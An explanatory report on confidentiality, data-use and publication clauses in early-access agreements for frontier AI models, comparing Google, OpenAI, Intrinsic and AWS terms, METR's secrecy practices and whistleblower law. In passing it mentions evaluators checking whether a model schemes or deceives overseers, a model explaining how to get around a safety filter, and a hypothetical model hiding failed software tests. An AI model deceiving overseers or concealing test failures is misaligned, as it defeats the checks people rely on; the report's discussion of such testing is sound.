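# Confidentiality, feedback and data-use terms in early-access agreements for frontier AI models

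## What early-access agreements are and how much of them is public

An early-access agreement is a contract under which an AI developer lets someone use a model, or a feature built on one, before releasing it to the public. The tester might be a bank trying out a coding assistant, a chatbot enthusiast, or a laboratory checking whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. In return, the tester accepts limits on what it may reveal and usually lets the developer learn from its use of the model.

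Much early access is ordinary product testing. A company wants to know whether a feature works for people who did not build it, and some customers will put up with faults to see it first. Safety testing has a different purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a check on the company's own claims about dangerous capabilities and as protection against blind spots. For GPT-5, outside teams examined how long the model could work on its own, whether it schemed or deceived its overseers, and how much it could help with laboratory work and hacking. OpenAI gave such teams early versions of its models, some without the usual safeguards, and let several teams read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

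Developers have an obvious reason to require secrecy from people who get early access. OpenAI has its assessors sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid a party to reveal defined information, so that it can show them unpublished material. Developers also have reason to include a disclaimer when a product is unfinished. Google's *Additional legal terms*, an undated form for people who want to test an unreleased product, requires applicants to acknowledge that the product may not work as intended and that this carries risks. A developer that hopes to learn from what testers type into a model also wants permission to use that text, and testers give it in the contract.

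### Who the testers are and what they sign

Business customers mostly accept standard terms on a screen. A click is enough to form the main contract with Google Cloud, the Google division that rents computing and AI models to companies. Under the Google Cloud Terms of Service, whoever clicks for a company also warrants that they have the authority to bind it, so an engineer who accepts the terms to try something out is making a legal representation on the employer's behalf. Google Cloud limits its early-access features to a closed group of invited testers, who may have to sign a "pre-general-availability agreement" with confidentiality provisions. Google uses "general availability" to mean full release and calls everything earlier "Pre-GA".

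A trusted-tester programme is a standing scheme that gives selected users unreleased products in return for feedback. The name is mainly Google's. Google Cloud (2014) announced that it was replacing the "confusing (and Google-specific)" label with plain Alpha and Beta stages, but Google Cloud used the label again for a Gemini programme in 2024. Google Labs uses it for experimental products, and in 2026 Google opened a Gemini App Trusted Tester Program for its consumer chatbot.

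Recruitment for these programmes resembles market research. Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* reports that Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge of Gemini, invited "power users" to apply through an online form. Applicants give their name, region, age and profession, how often they use AI tools, and their experience with rival assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Google has not said how many people it will take, and the article mentions no contract. Applicants who submit the survey on the Google Labs sign-up page let Google use their answers and identifying information to improve its products. They also promise "honest and constructive feedback" and agree to follow the separate Google Labs Trusted Testers Program Agreement.

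People who join such schemes as individuals may get an individual tester agreement. Google Workspace, Google's office software division, publishes a short one that takes effect when the tester presses "Submit". It is less clear which agreement covers artists and reviewers. They get access so that they can show the model in use or judge it in public, so when they publish is unusually important to the developer. They could be covered by an individual agreement or by an NDA with an embargo, which bans publishing before a set date.

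Outside evaluators, the independent organisations that test for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, deal with the developer more as contractors do. In two of the contract excerpts that OpenAI has released, the evaluator is the "Supplier" and its findings are "Supplier Work Product", the vocabulary of a contract for services. A third excerpt has a "Disclosing Party", a "Receiving Party" and a "Researcher", which is how NDAs usually read. OpenAI therefore seems to use at least two forms of contract. It also buys three sorts of work:

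- independent evaluations, in which outside teams apply their own methods;
- methodology reviews, such as the one for its open-weight model gpt-oss, in which assessors criticised OpenAI's tests instead of repeating them;
- probing by subject-matter experts, who try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in surveys.

OpenAI does not say which excerpt goes with which sort of work.

Government customers get the standard documents with extra restrictions. In one Google programme, they may use only test or experimental data unless Google authorises more. Governments also evaluate models through bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI lists its work with these two bodies separately from its third-party assessments, so the excerpts are a poor guide to what either has agreed to.

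### How the documents stack

A business tester rarely has a single contract. A company that joined Google Cloud's 2024 Gemini programme would be bound by five layers of text:

1. The main agreement. For most customers this is the Google Cloud Terms of Service, though a large customer may have signed a negotiated version.
2. The Service Specific Terms, a long web page of rules for particular products. Google Cloud was already incorporating these into the customer's agreement in 2021. Incorporation makes a text part of the contract without a separate signature.
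3. The preview terms, which form one section of that page under the title "Pre-GA Offerings Terms". A mirrored copy of the mid-2026 Google Cloud text applies them to anything labelled "Early Access", "Alpha", "Beta", "Preview" or "Experimental".
4. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, which add restrictions on use and then lift them for a list of named models on Google's agent platform. Single products can have their own rules within this layer, as the research agent Co-Scientist does.
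5. The programme opt-in. The Google Cloud terms for the Gemini for Google Cloud Trusted Tester Program concern Google's use of prompts and outputs, and they apply only to projects that use the programme's unreleased services.

Lawyers resolve conflicts between such layers by stating that one document will "govern" over another. Both documents stay in force, and the ranking decides only the points on which they conflict. The lower document still applies to anything the higher one doesn't address.

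For a company in the programme, which terms apply depends on the issue. The main agreement requires Google to handle customer data under a privacy and security document, the Cloud Data Processing Addendum. The opt-in terms allow Google to use the company's prompts to improve Google's products once it has aggregated, de-identified or pseudonymised the data. The opt-in terms prevail here because, on their own subject, they "govern over any conflicting agreements". They don't cover how much the company could recover if the preview caused it a loss, so the liability cap in the preview terms applies. Neither the opt-in nor the preview terms cover which law would apply to a lawsuit, so the main agreement applies, which for most customers means California law.

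The default ranking favors Google less than this example suggests. In what appears to be the text just before the October 2025 revision, Google Cloud ranked the data processing addendum first, then any order form, then the body of the agreement, and last its online terms, including the Service Specific Terms. Taken alone, that order would put the preview terms at the bottom. Under those terms, however, the addendum does not apply to previews unless Google has indicated otherwise, and a customer might reasonably object that the preview terms cannot override a document that ranks above them.

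Google can reply that its preview terms define previews as "not Services or Software", while the main agreement covers Services and Software. The main agreement applies to previews only because the preview terms extend it to them, "as amended by" the preview terms' own provisions. On that reading, the two documents don't conflict, so the ranking doesn't apply. This seems the better reading, but a customer with a negotiated agreement would have to check that agreement's definitions before relying on it.

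Google has also used a second route into testing, with a different order of precedence. The Google Cloud Pre-General Availability Program Agreement, dated 5 January 2023 in its footer, takes precedence over the rest of the customer's agreement, including the addendum. The application for a particular test and any special terms for that test take precedence over the programme agreement. Under its own terms, the application form prevails over the programme agreement, the terms for Google's office software "or other agreement", so a form completed by an employee can override a negotiated master agreement.

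Customers who have accepted the data processing addendum keep an amended version of it under the programme agreement but lose it by default under the preview terms. The programme agreement ends automatically for each product when it reaches general availability, and from that date only the main agreement applies.

Individual testers have fewer documents to reconcile. The Google Workspace template is "the entire agreement between you and Google", but this also means that a tester who relies on an informal assurance from a programme manager has no other document to point to.

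### What Google and OpenAI have published

Google's public record consists of standard terms. OpenAI's consists of extracts from contracts with outside evaluators.

| Publisher | Document | Date of the text | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Terms of Service | 13 October 2025, amended since | Cloud and office-software customers |
| Google Cloud | Service Specific Terms, including the preview terms | Mid-2026 | The same customers, by incorporation |
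| Google Cloud | Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products | Undated, no earlier than April 2026 | Customers who use generative AI previews |
| Google Cloud | Opt-in terms, Gemini for Google Cloud Trusted Tester Program | 27 March 2024 | Customers who join the programme |
| Google Cloud | Pre-General Availability Program Agreement | 5 January 2023 | Customers who apply to test a product |
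| Google | Test application form | Undated | The same applicants |
| Google Workspace | Trusted Tester Agreement | Undated | Individual testers |
| OpenAI | Excerpts from assessors' contracts | 19 November 2025 | Outside evaluators |

The table covers two developers. It doesn't show what Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or xAI publish about access to unreleased models, so their absence is not evidence of secrecy.

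The dates matter because Google can change its web-page terms by posting a new version. Material changes normally take effect after 30 days, but changes for new functionality take effect immediately. Google Cloud's change log lists six revisions of the preview terms between April 2023 and May 2026. Under the latest revision, a customer's use of an unreleased component inside a released product does not cancel Google's unrelated commitments for that product. The log also shows that Google moved its office software under the Google Cloud Terms of Service in October 2025. The older programme agreement still calls that software "G Suite", its former name.

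Archived copies show how much can change between versions. An early text of the generative AI preview terms, at an address dated 24 April 2023, had special rules for health products that Google Cloud no longer lists. In November 2025, the same document's product-specific terms barred Co-Scientist users from using Google's name to endorse their publications without permission (Google Cloud, 2025). The later text omits this clause, so someone relying on the current page to check what a tester could say in December 2025 would get the wrong answer.

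### What a published text can prove

A template is better evidence of what a developer offers than of what any particular partner signed. Under Google's terms, if a customer has signed an offline version for the same account, that version applies instead. Large companies are the most likely to have negotiated an offline version, and also the most likely to appear in a launch announcement praising a new model. For those testers, the public template may be only the starting point of a private negotiation.

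The public knows only the parts of OpenAI's agreements that the company chose to release, as "illustrative" excerpts with at least one marked omission. One excerpt defines confidential information to include "the terms and conditions of this Agreement", so an evaluator bound by that wording cannot simply publish its contract to show how free it was. OpenAI names three organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, whose reports came out after it had reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy. This does not show that any of the three signed the clauses as printed, which may come from other evaluators' contracts or from other years.

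The least information is public about the consumer programmes. The Google Workspace agreement is an undated general template that mentions neither Gemini nor any other product. It shares the "trusted tester" name with the Gemini app programme, but nothing public shows that the app's testers sign it. The Google Labs agreement is named on the sign-up page, but no public copy of its text has been found. A tester in either programme who describes the terms from memory may be right, but the description can't be checked until someone produces the document.

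## Confidentiality: what a tester may say and for how long

A tester who describes the terms of an early-access agreement may be breaking it. OpenAI's contract excerpts make the contract's terms confidential, as do the tester terms of Intrinsic, an Alphabet robotics company. Google Workspace's template has no such rule, but its testers are not allowed to share their own feedback with others.

Intrinsic's *Our Trusted Tester Terms* (2023) cover robotics products, not a frontier chatbot, but they are a useful comparison because they come from Google's corporate family and settle several points that the shorter Google Workspace template leaves open.

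OpenAI's supplier and researcher excerpts seem to come from different contract forms, so an evaluator who signed the supplier wording can't assume that the longer list of exceptions or the time limit in the researcher excerpt applies.

| | Google Workspace | Intrinsic | OpenAI, supplier excerpts | OpenAI, researcher excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's own findings | Secret once submitted | Secret if given as feedback | Secret | Secret if from an unreleased version, unless OpenAI approves |
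| Information the tester already knew | Exempt | No exemption | Exempt if the tester can prove it | Exempt if the tester can document it |
| Public information | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Information from a third party | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Independently developed information | No exemption | Exempt | No exemption | Exempt, with conditions |
| Legal compulsion | Tester must tell Google | Tester may disclose, after notice | Not in the excerpts | Tester may disclose, after trying to limit it |
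| Duration | No end date | No end date | Not in the excerpts | Two years, longer for trade secrets |
| Return or destruction | Yes | No clause | Not in the excerpts | Not in the excerpt |

### What counts as confidential

None of these agreements limits confidentiality to documents labelled "confidential", as some NDAs do. Intrinsic comes closest, but it protects both information that it marks as confidential and anything that people would normally consider confidential in the circumstances. Google Workspace protects "any information that Google provides under this agreement", which on a literal reading includes an email about a rescheduled call. OpenAI's supplier wording extends to information that the evaluator "has or obtains access" to during the work, so it would cover a customer's name that the evaluator comes across in a shared folder, even if OpenAI never meant to show it.

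The definitions also cover information that the tester creates. If a Google Workspace tester writes in a survey that a calendar feature gives made-up meeting times, that comment becomes confidential, and the tester may not repeat it to a colleague. An opinion that the tester never submits is not literally "feedback", but explaining it would be hard without revealing how the product behaves.

OpenAI's supplier excerpts go further and cover both the outputs of unreleased models and the evaluator's work product. If such a model explains how to get around a safety filter, both the transcript and the evaluator's analysis of it are confidential. Publishing either requires OpenAI's approval under a separate research clause.

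Intrinsic extends secrecy to the existence of the agreement, the programme, the test products and the feedback, so a tester could not mention the work on a CV. But Intrinsic posts the terms on its website, and information that becomes public through no fault of the tester is exempt. The sensible reading is that a tester may say that Intrinsic has a tester programme but not that they are in it. OpenAI's supplier excerpts mention the contract's terms but not its existence, so an evaluator might be free to say that it has a contract with OpenAI but not what the contract requires.

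### Permitted uses and exceptions

A tester can breach these agreements by misusing confidential information, even without disclosing it. Google Workspace lets testers use the information only to evaluate Google's products. Intrinsic allows its use only for taking part in the programme as Intrinsic instructs, and OpenAI's supplier terms allow it only for performing services for OpenAI. A consultant who learns of a coming feature and advises a client to delay buying a rival product, without mentioning the feature, has used the information for a purpose these terms don't allow.

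Exceptions to confidentiality matter most to testers who work in the same field as the developer. A company that builds its own AI tools may have had an idea before seeing it in a preview, or may reach it later without help. Google Workspace's terms exempt what the tester already knew but not what it later works out independently, while Intrinsic's exempt later independent work but not prior knowledge.

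OpenAI's researcher excerpt exempts both prior knowledge and independently developed information, but the second exemption applies only if the people who developed the information had no access to OpenAI's secrets. A one-person consultancy cannot meet that condition after its first briefing. A larger evaluator could meet it by separating the staff who have access from those who don't and recording who saw what. The supplier excerpts omit the exemption for independent development, and an evaluator that relies on prior knowledge must be able to show that it held the information "without restriction as to use or disclosure".

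### When the law demands disclosure

A court can order a tester to hand over documents regardless of the contract, so NDAs mostly regulate how the tester responds to such an order. Google Workspace's template requires the tester to tell Google about the order immediately, with no exception if a court forbids the tester to tell anyone. Intrinsic avoids that conflict by requiring notice only "to the extent permitted by law". Its testers must also cooperate if Intrinsic challenges the order.

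OpenAI's researcher excerpt puts more of the work on the recipient, who must make "diligent reasonable efforts" to limit the disclosure and to obtain confidential treatment or a protective order. The recipient must also let the other side take part in the proceeding. An academic or a small nonprofit would probably need a lawyer to do this, and the excerpt doesn't specify who pays.

### How long the duty lasts

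Confidentiality obligations continue after the agreement ends. Either side can terminate the Google Workspace agreement immediately by written notice, but the confidentiality section survives with no end date. Intrinsic's agreement expires automatically after 12 weeks, and its confidentiality section also survives.

Once the product launches, the exemption for public information lets a tester discuss what has become public, but nothing more. Suppose a Google Workspace tester reports a fault in March and Google releases the product in June without fixing it. The tester can describe the fault, which is now public, but because the March report is still confidential feedback, they can't reveal that Google was told about the fault three months before the release.

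OpenAI's researcher excerpt is the only one of these texts with a time limit on confidentiality. Each piece of information stops being confidential two years after it is disclosed, unless it is a trade secret. Suppose OpenAI briefs a researcher on 2 March 2026 about a launch planned for June, a product name that it later abandons, and an unpublished training method. On 20 April it sends the researcher an internal schedule for the remaining tests. OpenAI releases the model on 1 June.

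- The launch date becomes free on 1 June 2026, because it is now public.
- The abandoned name becomes free after 2 March 2028, assuming that it is not a trade secret.
- The test schedule becomes free after 20 April 2028, on the same assumption. It has its own two-year period, so the researcher needs a record of when each document arrived.
- The training method, if it is a trade secret, stays confidential for as long as it remains one. If OpenAI publishes the method on 1 October 2029, the duty ends that day. If OpenAI never does, the duty could last indefinitely.

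The exception for trade secrets could cover much of what the rule would otherwise let a tester disclose. In broad terms, US law treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Much of what a frontier developer tells an evaluator about an unreleased model might qualify. The excerpt has no procedure for deciding what does, so a careful researcher would have to ask OpenAI or stay silent.

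Testers can also lose their records when they leave a programme. When the Google Workspace agreement ends, the tester must return all submissions and confidential information or, if Google prefers, destroy them. Google can ask for written certification of this. A tester who complies keeps no copy of the feedback and would have trouble proving later what it contained.

### What reviewers have said about their terms

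Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, writes that OpenAI invited him to a "preview event" at its headquarters, for which he had to sign an NDA and a video release waiver. He suspected the event concerned either GPT-5 or OpenAI's open-weight models, so he apparently agreed to secrecy before he knew what he would be testing. OpenAI then gave him and four other developers early access and filmed them trying the models.

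Willison described all this on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. He doesn't explain whether his NDA didn't cover its own existence or OpenAI allowed him to mention it once the model was out.

An embargo is a lighter restriction because it doesn't limit what a review says. Willison accepted one in 2025 when the chipmaker Nvidia sent him a preview unit of the DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI work. According to Willison, Nvidia requested no editorial input beyond the embargo date, and he would not have granted any. He also previewed Claude Code for web, an Anthropic coding agent, over a weekend and published on launch day without describing any terms.

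Willison's later disclosures are brief. In April 2026 he mentioned "some preview access" to GPT-5.5 (Willison, 2026). When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, he told readers he had not had early access (Willison, 2026).

Ethan Mollick, a business professor, disclosed early access to GPT-5.5 in *Sign of the future* and to Claude Fable 5 in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, both posts in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. In the GPT-5.5 post, he said that he takes no money from AI labs and that OpenAI had not seen the post in advance. He also apologised for possible errors because he didn't yet know all the details of the launch, which suggests that he wrote the post before the launch. Neither post mentions an NDA or an embargo.

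Mollick's silence about any agreement doesn't show that he signed nothing, because a reviewer under terms like Intrinsic's could not mention them. Publication on launch day doesn't settle the question either, since a reviewer might choose that day to attract readers even without an embargo. Willison's GPT-5 post shows that one named reviewer signed an NDA for one launch, but not what the NDA covered or how long it lasts.

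### What compliance takes

An organisation that tests models for several competing developers has to keep each one's secrets from the others, from the public and from most of its own staff. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, said in February 2026 that it sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. The levels cover its access to models, its relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. Staff put the level at the front of document titles and Slack channel names so nobody has to remember it.

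METR handles unreleased models most strictly. It gives each one an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff refer to its maker as the "playful-panda lab" even when both speakers know which company that is. Only researchers on that evaluation can run the model or see its outputs, and they work in a private copy of METR's code that other staff can't open. METR says these steps protect against leaks, but they could also help it claim an exemption for independent development, because it could show which employees never saw a developer's information.

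New staff go through one-to-one training in which a colleague plays a curious outsider and asks sensitive questions. METR warns them about the less obvious ways to leak:

- a calendar entry that appears on the display outside a meeting room;
- a discussion in a room with poor soundproofing;
- a bet on a public prediction market about something they may have inside knowledge of;
- a denial that METR has access to a model.

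If METR staff denied having access whenever they lacked it, a refusal to answer would imply that they had it. The rule against denials therefore prevents a journalist or rival developer from learning much when METR declines to comment. METR also logs slips and near-misses and reviews them afterwards.

Under these rules, METR's staff may comment on developers only where public information supports the comment. They may say that a particular company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that one model outperformed another on METR's tests. Outside official communications, METR asks them to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no developer has a model close to being able to do a given task, because listeners might take these as hints about models METR has seen in private. The drawback is that some of the people who know most about unreleased models can't correct public misconceptions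 about what those models can do.

METR doesn't say which of these measures a developer's contract requires and which it chose itself. The system would be expensive for a small evaluator to copy, especially with METR's added security, which includes approved devices, monitoring of account activity and at least one security audit a year. An individual tester has the same kind of duty without this support.

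### Whether a tester may report a danger

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that an unreleased model is much more helpful for making a pathogen than its developer has claimed. The evaluator can tell the developer. Under OpenAI's supplier wording, telling anyone else would disclose confidential findings, and none of the published clauses has an exception for public safety. The provisions that allow legally compelled disclosure don't apply, because nobody has ordered the evaluator to speak. Any right to report the finding to others must come from legislation or the developer's permission.

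The broadest US protection is an immunity that the Defend Trade Secrets Act added to the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter in 2016. An individual is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal. Because the provision applies to any "individual", it protects an evaluator's researcher or an unpaid product tester as well as the developer's own engineers. It is less clear that an evaluator could claim the immunity as an organisation.

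The immunity has gaps that matter for AI testing. It covers only reports of suspected violations of law, and a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law. The provision also refers only to liability under trade secret law, but a developer could sue a tester for breach of contract. A court might refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime, but that would depend on the judge's view of public policy, not the provision's text. The immunity also does not cover a report to a journalist or to a foreign body such as the UK AI Security Institute.

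The same law requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, a term that here includes individual contractors and consultants. An employer that omits this notice can't recover exemplary damages or attorney fees from the employee in a trade secret case, but the immunity applies either way. The Google Workspace and Intrinsic templates don't contain the notice, and neither do OpenAI's excerpts, although the full contracts may. Whether Google and Intrinsic need one depends on whether an unpaid tester is "performing work as a contractor".

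California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers more kinds of danger but fewer people. According to the bill digest on Plural Policy, a large frontier developer must provide an anonymous internal channel through which a "covered employee" can report a good-faith belief that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers must give employees yearly written notice of their rights and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

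SB 53 limits "covered employee" to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside evaluator's staff may do this work, but they are not the developer's employees, so these protections don't cover them. SB 53 might still help them indirectly, because it imposes duties on developers, and a tester who suspects a breach of one can report it as a "suspected violation of law" under the federal immunity.

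EU law is the most favourable to outside evaluators. Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, applies the EU's Whistleblowing Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees from retaliation. Under Article 21 of the Directive, people who follow its procedures and reasonably believe that disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach don't count as having violated a confidentiality restriction. A consumer who tests a chatbot at home probably wouldn't be protected, because the Directive concerns information people acquire through work.

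According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, this protection did not automatically apply to AI Act reports before 2 August 2026, and some member states may be slow to implement it. The European Commission's AI Office has a tool for confidential reports and aims to acknowledge them within seven working days. As in the United States, the report must concern a breach of the law, so an alarming test result may not be enough.

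A developer can permit more than any of these laws does. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with strong hacking ability, to find flaws in software. A flaw that one partner finds may threaten everyone who runs the same program, but Quartz (2026) reported that partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. Lawmakers and others objected that this could disadvantage smaller organisations.

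Anthropic relaxed the rule in May 2026, telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings with regulators, other companies, the media or the public (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). They must still follow responsible-disclosure norms, which usually means giving a program's maker time to fix a flaw before publicising it. Anthropic attributed the original secrecy to partners' worries about sharing sensitive findings and being targeted by attackers.

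Anthropic's spokesperson also said there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA", but acknowledged that the partners' agreements contained confidentiality protections. A tester can therefore truthfully deny having signed an NDA and still be bound to confidentiality. The new permission plainly covers flaws that Mythos finds in other software, but it is unclear from either news report whether a partner could speak as freely about a danger in Mythos itself.

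## Getting permission to publish outputs and test results

A tester who wants to post a generated video, show a transcript at a conference or publish a test score needs to know what the contract allows. The whistleblower laws protect some people who report a danger, but they don't help with these uses.

### How far a publication limit can go

A contract can limit publication in six ways, from weakest to strongest:

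1. Notice: the tester tells the developer before publishing. The developer can prepare a reply but can't change the text.
2. Comment: the developer sees a draft and can point out mistakes, but the tester decides what to do about them.
3. Embargo: the tester must wait until a set date, as Willison did with Nvidia's computer.
4. Removal of confidential details: the developer can strike out secrets, and the tester can publish the rest.
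5. Approval right: the tester can publish only if the developer agrees. Artists who tested OpenAI's video model Sora complained in 2024 that OpenAI had to approve their outputs.
6. Outright ban: the tester can't publish at all, and the contract has no procedure for asking.

The details of a clause can make it more restrictive. If a tester must wait for the developer's comments before publishing and the contract sets no deadline for them, the right to comment works like an embargo with no end date. A right to remove confidential details becomes an approval right if the contract defines the whole result as confidential.

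### Google's default ban and its exemptions

Google Cloud's additional terms for generative AI previews are close to the strictest by default. Unless Google gives written permission, customers may use a preview only for evaluation and testing, not commercially or in production, and may not "disclose Generated Output to a third party". For example, a bank's analysts could read a report summary written by a preview model but couldn't send it to a client. Google can give permission in a product's documentation or an order form, so a tester should check both before asking.

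The ban on disclosing outputs dates back to at least September 2023, when Google Cloud listed it with four other restrictions, including bans on clinical use and on using outputs to develop competing models. By December 2023, only the bans on production use and disclosure remained on the list. Google Cloud also applied its general rules for generative AI services to previews, so customers could still be bound by those rules to a restriction no longer on the list.

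The larger changes came after September 2025:

| Text | Default restrictions | Exempt from them | Publishing work done with Co-Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | No production use or disclosure of outputs | Nothing | No specific rule |
| 18 November 2025 | The same, and use only for evaluation and testing | Nothing | Prior written agreement |
| 22 April 2026 | As in November | 12 named models, through one platform's API | Prior written agreement |
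| Copy from July 2026 | As in November | 15 named models, paid previews and Co-Scientist, on that platform | No specific rule |
| Copy from December 2026 | As in November | 17 named models, paid previews and Co-Scientist, on that platform | No specific rule |

The platform is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), where companies build their own applications. Customers can put its preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro into a commercial product and publish the model's output. The exemption for paid previews may matter more than the list of named models, because it could cover a new model before Google adds it to the list, but these terms don't define "paid".

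Testers elsewhere in Google Cloud don't get these exemptions. If a company in Google Cloud's 2024 Gemini programme tests an unreleased coding assistant outside the Agent Platform, it still needs written permission to show anyone else the code the assistant produces.

Google also changes the list of exempt models without showing a version date. AlphaGenome, its model for studying DNA, was on the list in July 2026 but not in September, and AlphaGenome 2 was on it by December. Google could remove a model because it has released it, in which case the preview ban no longer applies, or because it has withdrawn the exemption. A tester who relies on an exemption should save a dated copy of the terms.

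Providers commonly keep the power to change their terms, as Google does. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools and found that the overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change them at any time.

### The Co-Scientist clause

Co-Scientist generates and explores proposals for scientific research, so its users are likely to want to publish. In November 2025, Google Cloud required them to get written agreement (an email was enough) before publishing work "based on or in connection with" their use of it. They also had to cite Google's paper on Co-Scientist.

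The words "in connection with" made this clause broad. A laboratory that tested 50 of Co-Scientist's proposals and found most useless would have needed Google's agreement to publish that finding, even if its paper quoted none of the proposals. The clause set no deadline for Google to answer and no limit on Google's reasons for refusing.

The clause was still in Google Cloud's version dated 22 April 2026 but is missing from the copy saved in July. Google removed it around the time it exempted Co-Scientist from the default restrictions.

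Co-Scientist users on the Agent Platform no longer need Google's agreement to publish under these terms, but the terms still forbid plagiarism, academic dishonesty and using outputs without reviewing, verifying and meaningfully modifying them. Read literally, the modification requirement could stop a researcher from printing an unedited proposal in an appendix, although it seems to be aimed at people who act on proposals without checking them.

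The current terms also don't address work done under the old clause. A researcher who used Co-Scientist in January 2026 and wants to publish now could reasonably argue that the current terms apply, but emailing Google first would be an easy precaution.

### OpenAI's research-publication clause

OpenAI's supplier excerpts give outside evaluators who meet three conditions the right to use their findings for research, academic publication, science and education.

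First, the use must not be "commercial in nature". A journal article would normally meet this condition. It is less clear whether a for-profit evaluator could post a free report that also advertises its services.

Second, the publication must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's prior written permission. Here, confidential information includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs and anything the evaluator discovers by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the evaluator's "proposed publication date", regardless of when the evaluator tested it.

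Third, OpenAI must review the work and approve it in writing before "any publication or disclosure", even if the work contains nothing confidential. "Disclosure" seems to cover even a private talk or a draft sent to a colleague.

Suppose an evaluator tests an OpenAI model in early May 2026, before its planned release on 1 June, and finds that it hides failed software tests in 12 of 100 attempts.

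- The evaluator submits a paper on 10 May and proposes to publish it on 20 May. The finding is confidential on that date, so OpenAI must permit its disclosure as well as approve the paper. One letter could presumably do both.
- The evaluator submits the same paper on 10 May but proposes to publish it on 2 June. If OpenAI releases the model on time, the finding is no longer confidential under this definition, but the paper still needs approval. If OpenAI postpones the release to July, the finding is still confidential on 2 June.
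- The evaluator waits until 10 June, after the launch, and proposes to publish on 20 June. The paper still needs approval, and OpenAI can refuse it.

This example assumes that OpenAI releases the exact snapshot the evaluator tested. The definition of non-public models includes "versions and snapshots", and OpenAI might train the model further between the test and the launch. If it never releases the May snapshot, the finding of 12 in 100 stays confidential after 1 June.

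The evaluator could repeat the test on the released version. If that version hides failures in 3 of 100 attempts, the evaluator could seek approval to publish the new figure. But it couldn't report the fall from 12 to 3 without permission to disclose the old figure, although the comparison might be the best evidence of whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. Results from models without the usual safeguards would also remain confidential under this definition if OpenAI never released those models.

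OpenAI's researcher excerpt is more permissive. It exempts information in a noncommercial research publication from confidentiality if OpenAI approves the information or if it comes from the publicly available version. Under this wording, a researcher could publish the public version's figure of 3 in 100 without approval but would need approval to publish the figure of 12. Another part of the full contract might still require review.

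The excerpts leave several practical questions open:

- How long does OpenAI have to answer, and does silence count as refusal?
- Can OpenAI refuse a paper that is accurate and contains no secrets?
- Does a release limited to business customers count as a release to the general public?
- May an evaluator tell anyone that OpenAI refused approval?

OpenAI marked an omission just before the research clause, so the full contract may answer some of these.

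The research clause is better read as using its own definition of confidential information, rather than the general one in the supplier excerpts. The general definition covers all of the evaluator's work product and doesn't mention a launch. If it applied to research publications, findings would stay confidential even after the model's release, and there would be little point in checking whether the model was public on the proposed publication date. However, the research clause's definition begins "includes without limitation", which gives OpenAI room to argue against this reading.

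### Whether testers may publish benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so its result can be a single number. Terms that forbid testers from publishing a model's outputs may therefore still let them publish its score.

Google's preview terms ban customers by default from disclosing "Generated Output", which Google defined in 2023 as data or content that the product generates from the customer's data. A customer who calculates that a preview answered 71% of questions correctly has produced that figure itself, so the ban arguably doesn't cover it. Publishing the answers so that others could check the score would break the ban. Sending them to an outside grader, or to another company's model for automatic grading, might break it too. Google's other terms for previews also apply, so a tester would need to check those for a separate rule on benchmarks.

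Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has different rules for released and unreleased products. Its service terms (AWS, 2026) allow customers to publish benchmarks of its services if they include everything needed to repeat the test. In return, AWS may test the customer's products and publish the results, even if the customer's own terms forbid this. That condition matters most to rival AI developers, which may not want AWS to publish tests of their models.

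For betas and previews, AWS treats a tester's observations about performance as confidential and allows their use only for internal evaluation. Even the existence of a beta is confidential. A consultancy that scored a released model at 71% and a preview at 78% could publish the 71% score, with its method, but not the 78% score. Once AWS releases the product, the consultancy can run the benchmark again, but the terms for betas set no date after which it can publish the preview score.

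These AWS rules come from the version dated 11 May 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists a later version dated 13 October 2026, so a tester should check whether the rules have changed.

OpenAI's service terms, updated on 13 November 2026, offer betas "as-is" to allow "testing and evaluation". The section on betas doesn't require secrecy or restrict benchmarks. For the public API, OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research publications and generally lets users post outputs if they review them first and label them as AI-generated. Nothing in these public terms cancels a separate NDA, so a tester who has signed one can't use them to get out of it.

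OpenAI restricts one kind of output even for released products. Its service terms allow only noncommercial use of ChatGPT's spoken replies and bar users from distributing them as standalone audio files. A reviewer could describe how natural the voice sounds but couldn't post a recording by itself.

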